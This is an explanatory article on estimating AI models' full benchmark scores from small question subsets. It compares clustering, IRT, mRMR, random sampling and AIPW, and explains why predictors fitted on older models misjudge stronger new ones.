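# Whether a benchmark subset chosen on today's AI models still works for later models and new domains

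## How a benchmark subset is chosen and what it should represent

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, has about 14,000 questions across 57 subjects, and developers may run such an exam dozens of times to track a model's progress during training. Agents are even more expensive to test. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a single task can take hours of computing. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. One of those benchmarks was already a reduced version of a larger set of software-repair tasks.

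Researchers commonly pick a small subset of a benchmark's questions, run each new model on only those, and use the results to estimate its score on the full benchmark. They usually pick the questions based on how existing models answered, but they want to test later models, which may answer differently.

### Two steps: choosing and predicting

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with one row per model and one column per question. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a fraction if an agent tried the task several times. The average of a complete row is that model's full score. Source models have already been run on every question, so their rows are complete. Target models have results only for the few questions in the subset.

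*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) divides benchmark prediction into two steps. The first is to choose the subset. The second is to build a predictor, a formula that estimates a target model's full score from its results on the subset. The simplest predictor is the average of those results. Most methods instead fit a regression on the source models, whose full scores are known.

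Either step can fail on its own. A subset may stop resembling the benchmark, for instance because every new model gets all of its questions right. Or the questions may still be a fair sample of the benchmark, but the formula, fitted on last year's models, estimates this year's scores wrongly. Studies usually measure the error in the final estimate as the estimation gap, the difference between a model's true score and its estimated score. If a model's true score is 62% and the estimate is 59%, the gap is 3 percentage points. Studies report the average gap over all target models.

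### How the main methods pick questions

Random sampling needs no source models. It estimates a model's score by averaging its results on randomly drawn questions. The error shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of questions. For a model whose true score is 70%, 100 random questions give a standard error of about 4.6 points, and halving that takes 400 questions. Stratified sampling improves on this slightly by drawing evenly from each subject, so that no subject is left out by chance.

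All more elaborate methods are designed to achieve a lower error than that by exploiting repetition in the table. If every model gets two questions either both right or both wrong, the subset needs only one of them.

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, built a method on this idea for classification tasks, where a model assigns a probability to each possible label. For every pair of questions, they measured how strongly the probabilities of the correct labels correlate across the source models, and treated questions with a stronger correlation as closer together. A clustering algorithm then picks a handful of questions, called anchor points, so that every other question is as close as possible to one of them. Each anchor is weighted by the size of its cluster. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into clusters of 500, 300 and 200, and a new model assigns probabilities of 0.9,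 0.6 and 0.2 to the correct labels for the three anchors. Its weighted score is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04, or 0.67. Across 87 combinations of model and prompt, using 1 to 30 anchors ranked the models better than using the same number of random questions. Later researchers often cluster on right-or-wrong results instead, which works for benchmarks without label probabilities.

Right-or-wrong patterns contain a lot of coincidence, though, especially when a new model has an unusual specialty. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, therefore replaced each question's long column of results with a short description taken from item response theory (IRT), the statistics behind exams such as the SAT. IRT gives the chance that model *l* answers question *i* correctly as

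$$p_{il} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i\cdot\theta_l+\beta_i)}$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's abilities, *α* for which abilities the question calls on and how strongly, and *β* for the question's difficulty. With a single ability and *α* set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. A larger *α* makes this probability rise faster with ability, so the question better separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

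The tinyBenchmarks procedure fits these values on the source models, clusters the questions by their *α* and *β*, and keeps the question nearest the center of each cluster. A new model's answers on the subset give an estimate of *θ*, which the formula uses to predict the probability that the model would answer each remaining question correctly. Adding these probabilities to the model's actual scores on the subset and dividing by the total number of questions gives an estimated full score. tinyBenchmarks recommends a version called gp-IRT, which blends this estimate with the cluster-weighted average and gives the average more weight when the subset is large or when the IRT formula predicted held-out source models badly. With results from 395 models, 100 MMLU questions were enough to estimate the full score to within about 2 points on average.

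Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, thought that 395 models were far too few to support IRT with up to 15 separate abilities. They collected results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks and used a single ability per benchmark. Their selection rule is different too:

1. Discard questions that over 95% of models answer correctly, or on which the results hardly vary.
2. Cut each benchmark to 350 questions by trying many random draws and keeping the draw that predicts best.
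3. Fit IRT, and compute how informative each question is at each level of ability. In the basic version this is *α*² × *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks where a model has an even chance of success.
4. Split the range of abilities into bands and keep the most informative question in each.

A flexible regression curve then converts the subset results into full scores. This method reduced 28,632 questions to 858, with a typical error of 1.24 points per benchmark and 0.58 on the average of all six. However, Step 1 discards any question that no source model can answer, because the results on it don't vary, and that question might have distinguished two later models.

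Newer work now uses these methods from 2023 and 2024 as baselines. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, use neither clustering nor IRT. They select the columns of the table that best predict the row averages, using an older technique called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A question's relevance is the mutual information between its results and the full score, and its overlap is its average mutual information with the questions already in the subset. The algorithm first picks the question with the highest relevance, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to overlap. Suppose question B has relevance 0.28 and overlap 0.28, while question C has relevance 0.20 and overlap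 0.05. Their ratios are 1 and 4, so the algorithm adds C, although B on its own is the better predictor. To predict the full score, Bowyer and colleagues use a regression that takes in pairs of questions as well as single ones. With 30 source models, this had smaller errors than the Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks methods on right-or-wrong benchmarks, and it ordered the models better. With very few source models, gp-IRT still had smaller errors.

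Researchers disagree about what makes a good question for a subset. Clustering produces a mix of easy, medium and hard questions, like the benchmark itself. The mRMR algorithm favors questions of medium difficulty, because those divide the source models. Vivek and colleagues had argued against selecting questions by how well they discriminate between models, because doing so drops the very easy and very hard questions and distorts the sample. Bowyer and colleagues accept the distortion because their regression corrects for it. But the plain average over the subset is then no longer a reliable estimate of the full benchmark score, so the accuracy of the result depends on the regression.

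Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of questions matters. Zhang and colleagues gave each method 50 questions per target model on 19 benchmarks. Compared with averaging scores on random questions, applying a simple regression to random questions cut the estimation gap by 37%, while gp-IRT, which selects its questions carefully, cut it by 30%. Picking the best of 10,000 random subsets raised the 37% only to 42%, so most of the gain came from the predictor. Bowyer and colleagues report that mRMR beats this random search on benchmarks scored right or wrong, but not consistently on those with graded scores.

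*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a commercial agent under continual development, may explain part of the conflict. Clustering on past answers did well when the subset was between 6% and 19% of the benchmark, but did worse than random sampling at 38%. At most subset sizes, the best method was simply to sort the questions by difficulty and draw from every level. Sophisticated selection probably helps when the subset is a tiny fraction of a huge benchmark, such as 100 questions out of 14,000, and helps much less when the benchmark has only a few hundred tasks. These findings apply to target models that resemble the source models. For stronger target models, the advantage over random sampling largely disappears.

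### Scores, order, and strengths and weaknesses

A subset can reproduce the full score, the order of the models, or the pattern of what each model is good and bad at. Success at one of these does not bring the others along. Take four models and a subset that happens to be harder than the benchmark it came from:

| Model | Full benchmark | Subset average | Estimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
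| B | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| C | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| D | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The four models are in the correct order, but every score is wrong, by 22.5 points on average. The scores still identify the best of the four, but anyone using them to check whether a model clears a 75% threshold would wrongly fail model A.

A predictor could recover the full score in all four rows of this table by taking two thirds of the subset score and adding 36.7. This works only while newer models fall on the same line. They can't do so indefinitely, because a model that answered the whole subset correctly would get an estimated full score of 103%.

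Two statistics measure how well a subset preserves the order of the models, and both run from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the models' ranks on the subset and their ranks on the full benchmark. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the subset had swapped B and C and changed nothing else, five of the six pairs would be in the right order, so tau would be (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and rho would be 0.80.

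Tau is the easier of the two to interpret. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) points out that (tau + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of models is in the right order, so a tau of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are correct. This is exact only when there are no ties. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.80 leaves 19 in the wrong order. It may therefore be less useful than it sounds, because those 19 will mostly be pairs of models with similar scores, which are the pairs people most want to compare.

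Even when score errors are small, models can end up in the wrong order. If two models truly score 70.0% and 70.6%, errors of half a point in opposite directions can swap them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 350 coding tasks for agents, therefore chose its 80-task version with a search that matches the systems' success rates and also penalizes pairs in the wrong order. Whether the order or the scores are harder to preserve depends on how far apart the models are and how exact the scores must be. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which selects whole datasets instead of single questions, found that small selections often kept the order in language tasks and time-series classification, but strict limits on score error required larger ones.

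A model's strengths and weaknesses are the hardest thing for a subset to preserve. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with overall accuracies within 5 points of each other. The median difference was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 by subject. A subset of 100 MMLU questions averages fewer than two per subject, so on its own it provides almost no information about a weakness in, for example, law. Anchor Points partly addresses this by using correlations between questions to predict a model's answers to questions it was not given. On a dataset of 872 film-review sentences, 30 anchors were enough to predict Falcon-7B's labels for the rest with 92% agreement. These predictions assume that the new model's weaknesses are correlated in the same way as the source models' weaknesses.

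Some recent benchmark subsets are chosen to preserve several properties of the full set at once. *ChartAct* (2026), a test of chart reading, selects its 300-item subset to minimize a weighted sum of differences from the full set in the accuracy of each pilot model (weight 5), the gaps between pairs of models (2), difficulty (2) and the mix of chart types (1.2). The weights are a judgment about what users will want, and a user who cares mainly about one type of chart would set them differently.

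### New models and new material

A subset can become unreliable when a new model adds a row to the table, because the methods above all assume that the row will look something like the earlier ones. Vivek and colleagues warn that the correlations among source models do not always carry over to a given target. Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones, and for rapid jumps in capability. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets on models much better or much worse than the source models. With agents, a change to the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and retries, can also add a row without a new model, because performance depends on the scaffold too.

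When a benchmark's maintainers add questions, or someone applies a selection method to another subject or language, no model has answered the new questions yet. Correlations, IRT values and mutual information are all calculated from past answers, so they can't be used to select questions until some models have answered them. *Scales++* (2025) doesn't need past answers because it chooses questions by the mental skills they demand.

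## What statistical theory guarantees for a model not yet tested

A new model may answer very differently from all earlier models, so a guarantee about its score can't rest on their answers. Random sampling provides a guarantee without using those answers, because any model's average score on randomly drawn questions is likely to be close to its score on the full benchmark. The likely error depends only on the number of questions drawn and the model's accuracy.

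### The error of a random sample

Zhang and colleagues state the bound using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. For a model with full score *p* and a sample of *n* random questions, the sample average differs from *p* by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\alpha n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − *α*. No term in this formula refers to source models.

If a model's true score is 80%, its score on 50 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every benchmark score. Sampling errors roughly follow a bell curve, so the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors, or 4.5 points here. The standard error would be 7.1 points for a model with a true score of 50% and 3.1 points for one at 95%. If the 50 questions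 come from a 200-question benchmark, the standard error for the 80% model falls from 5.7 to 4.9 points, because the subset already includes a quarter of the benchmark.

Chebyshev's inequality gives a very cautious 95% margin of 25 points in this example, compared with 11 from the bell curve. But the bell-curve margin is slightly too narrow for small samples. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bell-curve formula also gives a margin of zero for a model that answers every question correctly. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which avoids both problems. For 40 right answers out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%, and for 50 out of 50, from 93% to 100%.

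Comparing two models is harder than scoring one. If each model's score has a standard error of 5.7 points on its own random sample of 50 questions, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 8.0 points. Miller shows that giving both models the same questions reduces this error, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference falls to 5.7 points. Fifty random questions therefore can't reliably separate two models that are 5 points apart.

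The guarantee also depends on how the questions are drawn. Drawing whole groups of related questions gives less information than drawing the same number of questions individually. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points when treating passages as the units drawn, against 0.44 when treating every question as independent. The probability in the bound refers to repeated draws of questions. A random subset kept for years is a single draw, and if it happens to contain too much algebra, it will overstate the score of every later model that is good at algebra. The bound still holds for any one future model, as long as nobody has trained the model on those questions.

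### Why a fitted predictor has no such protection

Using a predictor fitted on source models means giving up the guarantee and assuming that subset results relate to full scores in the same way for new models as for old ones. Testing the predictor on held-out source models checks this assumption only for models from the same pool.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 questions that require recalling a fact and 40 that require several steps of reasoning. All the old models are equally good at both, so a model that scores 55% on recall also scores 55% on multi-step questions. A subset made up only of recall questions then predicts every old model's full score very well. Two new models arrive:

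| Model | Recall (60 questions) | Multi-step (40 questions) | Full score | Estimate from recall-only subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 79% | 85% |

The subset overestimates A by 20 points and B by 6, so it ranks A ahead of B even though B is 9 points better. Adding more recall questions doesn't help, because these errors don't come from sampling. A random sample can also rank them in the wrong order by chance, but that becomes less likely as the sample grows.

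Even if the questions were representative, the prediction formula could still fail. Suppose the benchmark's maintainers add multi-step questions to the subset so that it covers both skills, and fit a formula that weights the two skill scores. Each old model scores the same on both skills, so weights of 0.9 for recall and 0.1 for multi-step fit the old results perfectly, as do the true proportions, 0.6 and 0.4. The old results contain no evidence for preferring either pair. The first pair gives estimates of 85% for A and 83.5% for B, which is still the wrong order. The second gives 70% and 79%, which are both correct. Ridge regression, a common technique that penalizes large weights, would choose about 0.5 for each. That gives 65% and 77.5%, so the order is right but A's score is 5 points too low.

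Anyone who knew about the two skills could fix this by sampling questions for each in proportion to its share of the benchmark. But a new model's strengths may depend on a distinction between questions that nobody has labeled.

Real predictors have many more weights to set, often with fewer source models than questions in the subset. Many different sets of weights then fit the source models exactly, and the penalty determines which set is chosen. In their mRMR experiments, Bowyer and colleagues found that regression's advantage over Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks shrank as the number of source models per subset question approached zero. Their predictions were also consistently too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Regression tends to pull predictions for unusual cases toward the middle, which is a particular drawback when a new model is better than all the others.

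### Questions that become too easy

Questions can also lose their value without any change in the mix of skills. In the one-parameter version of IRT, where *α* is 1 for every question, the chance *p* of a right answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, measured in logits. The information that metabench uses to pick questions is the square of the rate at which *p* rises with ability, divided by the variance of the answer. In the one-parameter version, both the rate and the variance equal *p*(1 − *p*), so the information does too.

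When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer, *p*, is 0.5 and the question's information is 0.25, the maximum. When the model's ability is three logits above the difficulty, *p* is about 0.95 and the information is about 0.045. Fifty well-matched questions therefore give a standard error of 0.28 logits, while fifty questions that are three logits too easy give 0.67. Getting back to 0.28 would take about 277 of the easier questions, more than five times as many.

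This is consistent with the earlier result that the sampling error is smaller for a model at 95% than for one at 50%, because differences between models shrink faster than the error does as scores approach 100%. Two models one logit apart score 50% and 73% on questions matched to the weaker one. On questions three logits easier, they score 95% and 98%, a difference of about one and a half answers out of 50.

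If a subset consists of questions that were moderately difficult for last year's models, several new models may answer all of them correctly, even though the full benchmark still contains harder questions on which they differ. Any formula that uses only the subset results must then give these models the same estimated score. In the one-parameter model, the best-fitting ability for a perfect set of answers is infinite, so the predicted full score is 100%. These calculations all assume that each question is as difficult for new models as it was for old ones.

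### Subsets that look good by luck

Searching for a good subset creates a problem when there are few source models, because the candidate subsets are compared on only a fraction of them. One search method in Bowyer and colleagues' comparison draws 10,000 random subsets, fits a regression for each on 75% of the source models, and keeps the subset with the smallest error on the remaining 25%. With 30 source models, the choice among the 10,000 subsets depends on only seven or eight models.

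Suppose all 10,000 subsets are equally good, with an average error of 3 points and independent bell-curve errors. Any one subset has about a 0.07% chance of estimating all eight models to within 2 points, so about seven of the 10,000 would do so by luck. The search would pick one of these, with an average error of about 1 point on the eight models, but its error on the next model would still average 3 points.

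Searching for a good subset can help, because some subsets really are better than others. But the lowest error found is always partly luck, more so when more subsets are tried and less so when they are tested on more models. Closely related models help less than the same number of unrelated ones, because a subset that happens to work well for one will probably work well for its relatives too.

The remedy is to measure the winning subset's error on models that played no part in the search, as both Zhang and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues did. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the search did only slightly better on such models than a single random subset. Testing on new models removes the luck of the search from the reported error, but it doesn't show that the result holds for models unlike any in the pool.

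### Predicting first, then correcting

Predictions based on older models can still be useful for an unfamiliar model if they are corrected using a random sample of its results. Zhang and colleagues did this with augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a technique from survey statistics and medicine. They used the older models' answers to predict the new model's result on every question in the benchmark. They then ran the new model on a random sample of questions and measured the average difference between its actual and predicted results. Adding this difference to the average prediction for the whole benchmark gives the estimate.

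For a benchmark of *N* questions and a random sample *C* of *n* questions, with actual results *s* and predicted results *ŝ*, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{s}_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\left(s_i-\hat{s}_i\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues write the formula differently, but it simplifies to this one.

Model A from the earlier example shows why the method works. Suppose a predictor based on older models gives A a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so the first term is 90%. In a random sample of 50 questions with the typical mix, A correctly answers 27 of 30 recall questions and 8 of 20 multi-step questions, or 70% overall. The predictions were 20 points too high on average, so the estimate is 90 − 20 = 70%, A's true score.

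The correction removes bias from any predictions fixed in advance, however poor. Averaged over all possible random samples, the second term equals the average prediction error over the whole benchmark, so adding it to the average prediction gives the true score. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes AIPW as "safe" in this sense, because bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Zhang and colleagues fit their predictor on the same sampled questions they use for the correction, which can introduce a small bias. Their estimate is still consistent, meaning its error approaches zero as the sample grows.

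In the example above, AIPW did no better than plain random sampling because a prediction of 90% for every question cancels out of the formula and leaves the sample average. AIPW can do better only if the predictions distinguish the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. Suppose the predictor expected A to get 90% of recall questions and 40% of multi-step questions right, and an unlucky draw contained 35 recall questions and 15 multi-step ones. A would score about 75% on that sample. The average prediction would be 75% for the sample but 70% for the whole benchmark, so the formula would subtract the 5 points that came from the lopsided draw.

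The gain depends on the correlation *ρ* between predicted and actual results. According to Zhang and colleagues, the variance falls by a fraction of up to *ρ*²/(1 + *n*/*N*). When the sample is a tiny part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by 25%, which reduces a standard error of 5.7 points to 4.9. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 3.4, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged. Models unlike the source models are harder to predict, so AIPW helps least with them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its advantage was smaller when the target models were stronger than the source models.

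Misleading predictions can make the estimate less precise than the sample alone if the formula gives them full weight. If they marked every right answer as wrong and every wrong answer as right, for a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error would double. Zhang and colleagues largely prevent this by fitting the predictor to the new model's own sampled answers, because the fit gives little weight to useless information. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) describes a family of closely related estimators whose variance in large samples is never greater than that of the sample alone. This guarantee does not extend to a sample of 50 questions.

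*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit for a related problem, in which one AI model judges another's answers and experts mark a smaller number of them to correct the judge's errors. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, this correction can at most halve the number of expert marks needed. The proof concerns judges, so it sets no limit on predictions made from older models' results.

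### A method with guarantees, and what it assumes

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, extended this idea by letting the method choose which questions to ask. They describe each question and each model by a short list of numbers, learned from past results, which together give the chance of a right answer, much as in IRT. Testing a new model then works as follows:

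1. Start by assuming that the new model is an average older model, and predict its result on every question.
2. Draw one question at random, giving a higher chance to questions whose outcome is uncertain and, early on, to questions that would reveal most about the model's abilities.
3. Run the model on that question, record an estimate of its full score, and update the predictions.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then average the recorded estimates.

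If the drawn question had probability *q* of selection, a predicted chance of success *p̂* and an actual result *z* of 0 or 1, the estimate recorded in step 3 is

$$\phi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}_j+\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{z-\hat{p}}{q}$$

Dividing by *q* compensates for unequal chances of selection. A question with four times the average chance turns up four times as often, so its error counts a quarter as much each time. If every question has the same chance, *q* is 1/*N* and the formula becomes AIPW with a sample of one.

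The method's estimate is unbiased for any number of sampled questions, even if the new model does not resemble older ones and the predictions are poor. This requires the benchmark to be a fixed list of questions and the model's result on each to be a fixed 0 or 1, so that the only randomness comes from the choice of questions. Every question must have some chance of selection at every draw, and the draws must be with replacement, so the same question can come up twice. The predictions and selection probabilities at each step may depend only on earlier answers.

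The confidence interval also requires that the variance of the recorded estimates stabilize as the test goes on, that no single answer dominate the total, and that the weighted predictions not vary too much. Even then, its coverage is exactly 95% only in the limit of a very large test. Wu and colleagues considered a standard interval that is valid for a test of any size, but with 1,200 questions it would extend 157 points on either side of the estimate, which is useless for a score between 0% and 100%.

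They therefore checked the intervals on real results. They sorted about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard by release date, learned from the earlier half and tested the later half. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than 1 percentage point with the smallest samples, and it didn't vary systematically with release date or accuracy. With complete past results, the intervals were as narrow as those from random samples four to five times as large. For a question set without any past results, they estimated each question's description from similarly worded questions in another benchmark, and the gain was at most 1.32-fold.

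The saving would probably be smaller than fourfold to fivefold for a very different model. Public leaderboards contain many variants of the same base models, so the later half may have been fairly predictable from the earlier half. That similarity affects the width of the intervals but not their coverage.

Every question must keep a chance of selection, which rules out any fixed subset, including those chosen by clustering, IRT or mRMR. If a question can never be selected, the new model never answers it, so the error in the predicted answer can't be measured. Wu and colleagues note that, of the earlier methods for estimating scores from part of a benchmark, only Zhang and colleagues' AIPW offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model of how the answers arise. Meeting the requirement is less convenient than using a fixed subset, because each new model gets its own questions, one at a time.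 Two models also no longer share a set of questions, so comparing them loses some of the precision that Miller's paired comparison provides.

Wu and colleagues' interval is valid if the tester fixes the number of questions in advance. A tester who instead checks after every answer and stops when the result looks precise enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) constructed intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. These intervals narrow more slowly when the predictions don't match the new model, or when the draws concentrate on a few questions. On some of their synthetic datasets, drawing all questions with equal probability did better than the adaptive rules.

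Assuming a fixed score of 0 or 1 per question doesn't suit agents, which may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead spends a fixed budget on repeated runs and calculates the interval from how much results differ between runs of the same task. One version of these intervals has guaranteed coverage even when the test isn't very large. Another version was tried in a replay of results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each model configuration. It gave narrower intervals than an even allocation of runs in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

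## Experiments that choose on weaker models and test on stronger ones

Researchers can measure how badly a fitted predictor fails on better models by using models whose full scores they already know. They use the weaker ones as source models, treat the strongest as new, and compare the strongest models' estimated scores with their true scores.

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The smallest benchmark had 277 questions about whether one sentence implies another, and the largest was ImageNet, with 50,000 photographs to classify. The rest included exams in law, medicine and mathematics, but no agent tasks. Each benchmark had complete results for 83 to 448 models, and each method could use 50 questions per target model.

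The interpolation experiments used a random 75% of the models as source models and the other 25% as targets. The extrapolation experiments used the weakest half as source models and the strongest 30% as targets, leaving out the 20% in between. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. The table gives the average estimation gap over all 19 benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Choice of questions | Predictor | Random split | Stronger targets |
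|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random | Ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random draws | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random | Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Random | AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Lasso | Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Gradient descent | Linear regression | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Anchor Points clustering | Cluster-weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
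| Anchor Points clustering | Linear regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Clustering | IRT formula alone | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Clustering | gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Principal component analysis summarizes the table of results with a few patterns and uses them to fill in a new model's missing answers. Lasso is a regression that sets most weights to zero, so fitting it selects the questions and their weights together. The gradient-descent method also adjusts both at once.

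On the random split, nine of the ten alternatives had errors at least a fifth smaller than those of plain random sampling, averaged across benchmarks. With stronger targets, only AIPW still beat random sampling on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The search through 10,000 random draws was the best method on the random split, but with stronger targets it was worse than plain random sampling on every benchmark.

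### Same questions, different predictors

Plain random sampling and the simple regression both start from 50 randomly drawn questions. When the target models are stronger, averaging the answers gives a gap of 4.6 points, while using them in the regression gives 13.6. The questions therefore contain enough information to estimate a strong model's score about as well as a weak one's, and the extra 9 points come from the predictor. The difference is similar for Anchor Points. When the same clustering method chose the questions, the weighted average had a gap of 5.6 points and the regression 13.4.

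Larger subsets confirm this. With 200 questions instead of 50, the gap for the plain average fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points, but the gap for the regression fell only from 13.6 to 11.1.

Part of the regression's error probably comes from how it corrects for luck in the subset scores. Suppose the source models' full scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 6 points to each subset score. The best-fitting line then has a slope of 8²/(8² + 6²), or 0.64. If a source model scores 50% on the subset, the line gives an estimate of 46.4% for its full score. This is sensible, because a source model that scores so high has probably been lucky. But a much stronger model that scores 75% on the subset gets an estimate of 62.4%, which is 12.6 points too low if its full score is also 75%. A plain average would be more accurate for this model,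 even though the correction makes regression more accurate for models like the source models.

Ridge regression also gives zero weight to any question that every source model got wrong. Such a question can't help explain why some source models score higher than others, and the penalty on large weights then pushes its weight to zero. Suppose 15 of the 50 questions are like this, and two strong models take the test:

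| Model | Other 35 questions | 15 questions no source model solved | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 right | 3 right | 66% |
| Y | 28 right | 12 right | 80% |

If the regression weights the other 35 questions about equally, it ranks X ahead of Y, because Y's 12 correct answers on the hardest questions get no weight. A larger random subset would contain more such questions, but they wouldn't affect the estimate either. This may be one reason going from 50 to 200 questions helped the regression so little.

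The IRT methods did much better than regression, and gp-IRT did about as well as random sampling. They can estimate a higher ability for a new model than for any source model, which raises the new model's predicted score. But they rely on difficulty values fitted to weak models, and those values are imprecise for questions that hardly any source model solved.

AIPW's advantage over plain random sampling shrank from 30% on the random split to 13% with stronger targets, and to 2% when the subset had 200 questions. With stronger targets, averaging 100 random questions did better than using AIPW on 50, with a gap of 3.1 points compared with 4.0.

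Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method even on the random split. Their own results contradict this, since the average gap was 3.3 points for a plain average of 100 random questions but 2.9 for the regression on 50.

### What happens to the order of the models

An estimate that is too low for every strong model may still rank them correctly. In the example with the slope of 0.64, the estimates of all strong models move toward 40% in the same proportion, so the models stay in the same order. But ignoring the hardest questions changes the order, as with X and Y.

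Bowyer and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They drew 30 source models from the weakest half of a public leaderboard, selected 10% of the questions in each of seven benchmarks, and tested on the strongest 30% of models. They also ran a milder version with source models from the weakest 70%. In the table, "ridge" means ordinary ridge regression and "pairwise" means their regression with pairs of questions, which mRMR++ also uses as its predictor.

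| Method | Gap, similar models | Gap, weakest 70% | Gap, weakest half | Tau, similar models | Tau, weakest 70% | Tau, weakest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.770 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.770 | 0.757 | 0.767 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.731 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 0.744 | 0.698 | 0.687 |
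| Best of 10,000 draws, ridge | 1.9 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 0.776 | 0.549 | 0.462 |
| Best of 10,000 draws, pairwise | 1.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.595 |
| mRMR, ridge | 1.8 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 0.823 | 0.512 | 0.393 |
| mRMR++ | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 0.835 | 0.586 | 0.511 |

These gaps cannot be compared directly with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the subsets differ in size and the averages give more weight to benchmarks where the models' scores are close together.

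With similar models, mRMR++ had the smallest gap and the most accurate order. When the source models came from the weakest half, its tau fell from 0.835 to 0.511, so the share of model pairs in the right order dropped from about 92% to 76%. Random sampling's tau barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.758, on the same kind of target models. The fall for mRMR++ therefore isn't explained by the strongest models having closer scores and being harder to order.

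The table also gives some evidence about mRMR's choice of questions. With ridge regression as the predictor in both cases, mRMR's questions gave a better ranking than the best of 10,000 random draws when the models were similar (0.823 against 0.776), but a worse one when the source models came from the weakest half (0.393 against 0.462). The same reversal occurred with the pairwise regression.

A likely reason is that mRMR skips questions that every source model fails, because they have no mutual information with the full score. Leaving these questions out is harder to fix than a bad regression formula, because the tester has to run the new models again on more questions. If a random subset includes such questions, a tester who distrusts the regression can average all the answers already collected.

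Still, the predictor seems to account for more of the drop in tau than the choice of questions does. The best-of-10,000 subsets are drawn at random, and their tau also fell by 0.31 with ridge regression and by 0.20 with the pairwise version. mRMR's questions did only 0.07 to 0.08 worse than these. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the search keeps the random subset that best predicts the weak models, and that subset may suit strong models less well than an ordinary random one.

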